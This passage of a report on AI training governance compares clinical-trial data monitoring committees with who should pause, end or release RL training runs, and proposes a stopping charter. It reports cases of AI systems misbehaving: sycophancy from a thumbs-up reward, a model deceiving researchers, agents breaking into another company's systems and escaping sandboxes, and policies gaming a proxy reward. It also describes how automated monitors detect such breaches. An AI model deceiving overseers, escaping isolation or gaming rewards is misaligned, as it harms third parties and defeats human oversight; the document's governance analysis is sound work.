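Before each meeting, a statistician who is not on the committee prepares a report in two parts. The open part covers topics like recruitment and dropouts, and the sponsor can read it. The closed part compares outcomes between the treatment groups, and only the committee and that statistician see it. The FDA counts this comparison as unblinded even if the groups are labelled A and B, so it is still not safe to share. Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue, which can be a single sentence. If the committee recommends a change, it gives the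 sponsor only the data needed to decide.

The guidance also says that the committee should not judge whether individual events count towards the endpoint, because it knows which group is doing better. Likewise, the people who decide whether to stop a training run should not grade the responses.

The FDA acknowledges that a very strict definition of independence can exclude the most knowledgeable people. This is probably a bigger problem in AI, because few people outside the largest companies have experience with large RL runs.

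### The committee advises and the sponsor decides

A data monitoring committee can recommend stopping a clinical trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision. The sponsor cannot easily hide a warning it ignored, because the FDA may request the committee's minutes and interim data after the trial. The FDA also recommends that sponsors report every safety-related recommendation.

No systematic figures appear to exist on how often sponsors reject a committee's advice, which is usually confidential. More is known about trials that end for reasons unrelated to their results. Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues reported in 2014 that about a quarter of 1,017 trials ended early, most often because of poor recruitment. In a 2015 review of 905 terminated trials, Rebecca Williams and colleagues found that 21% ended because of data from the trial itself and 68% for other reasons.

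Sponsors sometimes stop clinical trials for commercial reasons. CONVINCE, a trial of the blood-pressure drug verapamil, had enrolled more than 16,000 patients when its sponsor closed it two years early for business reasons. A committee that could only make recommendations could not have kept the trial open.

A developer can also end a run because another project needs the processors. The developer should record the actual reason in writing, since outsiders may otherwise mistake a budget decision for a safety decision, or the reverse.

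### Pausing, rolling back, ending and blocking release

"Stopping" can refer to four different actions, which need not belong to the same person.

A pause halts both the training updates and anything the policy is doing, but keeps everything needed to resume. If the $100,000 example run lasts a week, a mistaken one-hour pause wastes only about $600 of processor time. A rollback discards the training after a chosen checkpoint, or replaces a model in service with an earlier version. It requires evidence about which version is better, and it cannot undo actions the policy has already taken. Ending a run gives up any improvement that further training might have brought. Blocking release keeps a model from the public, but the company can still train it or use it internally.

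More people can safely be allowed to pause a run than to end it. The power to resume a run needs as much protection as the power to pause or end it, because a pause does little good if the training team can cancel it an hour later.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please users, despite doubts among its testers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

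Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured it. The evaluations and A/B tests looked good, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

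The A/B tests and the new reward both measured whether users liked a response, so the tests were likely to miss flaws in the reward. The testers provided a more independent check, but the launch process didn't specify how much their doubts should count. A few vague impressions would be weak grounds for abandoning an update, but they could have justified a short delay to measure sycophancy directly. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

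In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Safety head Saachi Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive researchers during internal testing.

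The GPT-6.1 Astra decision was also about release, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* makes clear. A few days earlier, OpenAI had made a separate decision to pause the training of its most advanced models. The Astra case is evidence that a company will give up a planned product because of poor alignment test results, but not that a stopping rule ended a training run.

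### What companies have said about halting training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the highest threshold, Critical, the company requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

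In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

OpenAI had also discovered in July that its agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI then kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

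The same statement describes who can halt a run. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their outputs.

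On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI search-training run exploited a gap in the filtering of its isolated environment and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The alarm came within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run after 2.5 hours, according to 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that the run's reward already penalized such escapes and that OpenAI will not restart the run. A new run will include more measures to keep the agent on task.

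OpenAI paused training its latest models for the second time in three months. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company therefore set the condition for resuming and would also judge whether it had met it.

The technical means of stopping a run are now so fast that most of the remaining delay is the time people take to decide. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes OpenAI's November account of its safeguards. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

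Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, though it can still choose to pause. 北京商报 reports that the company paused non-essential training and froze the settings of some RL environments after some of its models escaped test environments. But without the commitment, outsiders have less reason to expect a pause next time.

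A 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was more tentative, saying that if available safeguards were insufficient, the response might include pausing deployment or further development.

All these policies and pauses concern dangerous capabilities or security failures. None of the three companies appears to have published a rule for stopping training when the gold reward falls. Training could therefore continue under all of these frameworks while a model slowly learns to pad its answers.

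Outsiders also have few ways to check a company's account of a pause. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some commenters on the August pause asked what evidence could show that OpenAI had met its own standard. Others suspected that companies might use safety pauses to explain away training runs that had gone badly. At the time, OpenAI was also under pressure from investors disappointed by its revenue growth.

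### What regulators can order

Drug regulators can stop a trial themselves. The FDA, for example, can impose a clinical hold, which forbids a sponsor to start or continue a trial. No AI regulator appears to have an equivalent routine power over training runs.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the authority to stop a run. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and call on the provider to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

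These powers mainly concern whether a model can be on the market. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could intervene in a training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit the EU rules and a California transparency law.

The US government looks unlikely to gain the power to halt training in the near future. Condon quotes President Donald Trump as saying in September 2026 that the country would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI has called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

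### Comparing five holders of authority

The table compares the main candidates. The entries are judgments based on the cases above, not measurements.

| Holder | Speed | Expertise | Access | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | Minutes | Best knowledge of the run | Complete | Strong | To its managers |
| Automatic rule | Seconds after results arrive | Limited to what its designers foresaw | Only the measurements it uses | Depends on who chose the settings | Easy to audit if fixed in advance |
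| Internal safety group | Minutes to hours | High | Whatever the company allows | Moderate | To company leaders and the board |
| Outside committee | Hours to days | High in statistics, variable in training | Whatever the contract guarantees | Low, if members have no other ties | To the public, if it can publish |
| Regulator | Usually weeks or longer | Limited for individual runs | Legal power to demand information | Little commercial, some political | To courts and legislators |

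The training team should be able to pause a run at any time, because its conflict of interest makes an unnecessary pause unlikely. The same conflict makes it the wrong group to decide whether an alarm was false. An automatic rule, such as EvalStop's, avoids this conflict, but it can also stop a healthy run if a software error corrupts the scores.

An internal safety group is fast and well informed enough to investigate most alarms. But its members report to managers who have an interest in finishing the run, and they may own shares that give them the same interest. An outside committee is better placed to decide whether the group handled an alarm properly. A regulator is too slow to respond to a fall in answer quality at checkpoint 15, but it could block the release of a dangerous model or penalize a company for ignoring its own rules.

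Outside experts can also serve only as advisers. OpenAI has announced a council that will advise on the boundary between useful capabilities and potential misuse. Such a council can improve evaluations, but it cannot replace a body that has the right to see gold results and receive a written answer.

### Whether to hide gold results from the training team

The FDA argues that people running a trial rarely need interim comparisons, and that seeing them can bias how they run it. A training team that can see the gold scores could bias its run in similar ways. It might buy extra labels only when the score is close to the boundary, or adjust the proxy until the gold raters stop complaining. Hiding the scores also protects the team from managers who press for an early answer.

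The case against hiding results from the training team is stronger than the case against hiding them in a medical trial. Patients may drop out after hearing a rumour about the results, a risk that doesn't exist in training. A drug should also stay the same throughout a trial, whereas the training team's job is to improve the policy. The team's engineers may also be the only people who would recognize that a broken answer template had caused a sudden drop in scores.

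A reasonable compromise is to divide the information as in the two-part report. The team sees the proxy reward, the KL divergence, response lengths and samples of the policy's answers to training prompts. A separate evaluator keeps the gold prompts and scores, and tells the team only whether to continue or pause. After an alarm, the evaluator releases the graded responses from that evaluation so that engineers can search for faults, and never uses those prompts again.

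These messages reveal very little about the gold data. Five looks have only six possible outcomes, a stop at one of the five or no stop. In a flat run with a 0.5% false-alarm chance at each look, the messages carry about 0.16 nats of information. By Russo and Zou's bound, this could inflate a later score on the same prompts by at most about 0.6 standard errors on average.

For short exploratory runs, the protection is probably not worth the lost information. The team can look at all the results if someone else holds a second gold measure for the final check.

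### Whether the rule should bind or advise

A binding stopping rule protects against wishful thinking, but it can't anticipate every fault in the data. In 1988, the monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial waited for missing data, as its advisory stopping boundary allowed. The drugs proved deadly, so the delay exposed patients to them for longer.

The value of letting reviewers overrule a stopping rule depends on how often its alarms are correct. Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs decline, and the rule catches 90% of these and falsely stops 2.5% of the 400 healthy runs. That gives 540 correct alarms and 10 false ones. If reviewers with good judgment cancel 80% of the false alarms but also 20% of the correct ones, they save 8 healthy runs and let 108 declining runs continue. Overruling is then worthwhile only if a false stop is at least 13.5 times as bad as a late stop.

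New labels are a better basis than opinion for overruling an alarm. A second test on fresh prompts, with 90% power and a 2.5% false-alarm rate, would cancel nearly all 10 false alarms and only 10% of the correct ones (54). If most runs are healthy, or the boundary is lenient, a larger share of alarms will be false and the second test will be more useful.

The pause after an alarm should therefore be binding, but reviewers can use their judgment about whether to end the run. They may resume only if fresh labels fail to confirm the decline, or if they have found and corrected a specific fault in the measurement. They should also be free to pause without an alarm. Testers had doubts about GPT-4o because they noticed something that no evaluation measured, and a rule based only on the planned measurements would not have taken those doubts into account.

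### Outside members when a run lasts days

Trial committees often meet every few months, but an RL run may be over in a week. The FDA warns that a committee may be impractical and of little value for a short trial. If the 400 steps of the example run take a week, each step takes about 25 minutes. A two-day wait for a meeting would last about 115 steps, enough for an exploit to grow from 1% of responses to all of them. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to end its September run. In that time, the example run would complete about six steps, and the exploit would reach only about 3%.

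Keeping the processors idle for 24 hours while the committee deliberates would also cost about $14,300. If the policy is safely isolated, the developer can instead let training continue and return to the earlier checkpoint if the committee recommends a stop. The extra computation is then wasted only if the run is stopped.

For short trials, the FDA suggests that the sponsor plan pauses at important points, such as before raising the dose, or appoint an independent monitor who can respond quickly. A developer could similarly pause before giving a policy access to new tools or releasing the next part of the computing budget, and keep an outside monitor on call throughout the run.

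The full committee could then oversee a whole programme of runs, as some trial committees do for related trials. It would approve the charter, review how the company had handled alarms and help decide whether to resume after serious ones. Outsiders would have little influence over an ordinary look in the middle of a run, but requiring an outsider to approve every look would either slow the work or lead to automatic approvals.

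Secrecy is a harder obstacle to outside monitoring than speed. Companies may refuse to show outsiders an unreleased model or its training methods. But an outside monitor can do much of the job without the weights or the code, because it mainly needs the gold scores, a sample of responses and the alarm log. The contract must also prohibit the company from withholding these when the results are bad.

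### A one-page charter

The charter below applies to the example run. Each of the three looks has a false-alarm rate of about 0.83%. The look at checkpoint 15 has about an 80% chance of detecting the decline since checkpoint 10, given a correlation of 0.5 between the two checkpoints' scores. The labels cost $10,800.

| Item | Provision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Halt training if true quality declines or a listed failure occurs |
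| Gold reward | Human grades on 900 fresh prompts per look, with the current and reference checkpoints in random order |
| Schedule | Looks at checkpoints 5, 10 and 15, with an automatic judge at every checkpoint |
| Reference | The best earlier checkpoint according to old labels, graded again at each look |
| Boundary | A decline of 2.39 standard errors, for a total false-alarm rate of at most 2.5% |
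| Immediate pause | Escape from isolation, private data sent elsewhere or monitoring disabled |
| Access to results | The evaluator, the safety group and the outside monitor see gold scores; the training team sees only "continue" or "pause" |
| Power to pause | Automatic at the boundary, and open to the team, the safety group and the monitor at any time |
| Power to resume | The safety group and the monitor together, with fresh labels or a corrected measurement fault |
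| Power to roll back or end | Company leadership, which must answer the safety group's recommendation in writing within two days |
| Release | A separate decision, based on new labels and failure counts for the chosen checkpoint |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator and monitor have no bonus or shares that depend on the run |
| Records | Every look, alarm, overruled recommendation and attempted repair, open to the outside committee |

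The safety group and the monitor should sign the charter before the first look. Any later change should require their agreement and apply only to labels nobody has collected yet.

A small laboratory can simplify these arrangements. A colleague from another project could act as evaluator, and a researcher from another institution could act as monitor. The head of the laboratory would still make the final decision, but would have to give written reasons for rejecting their advice.
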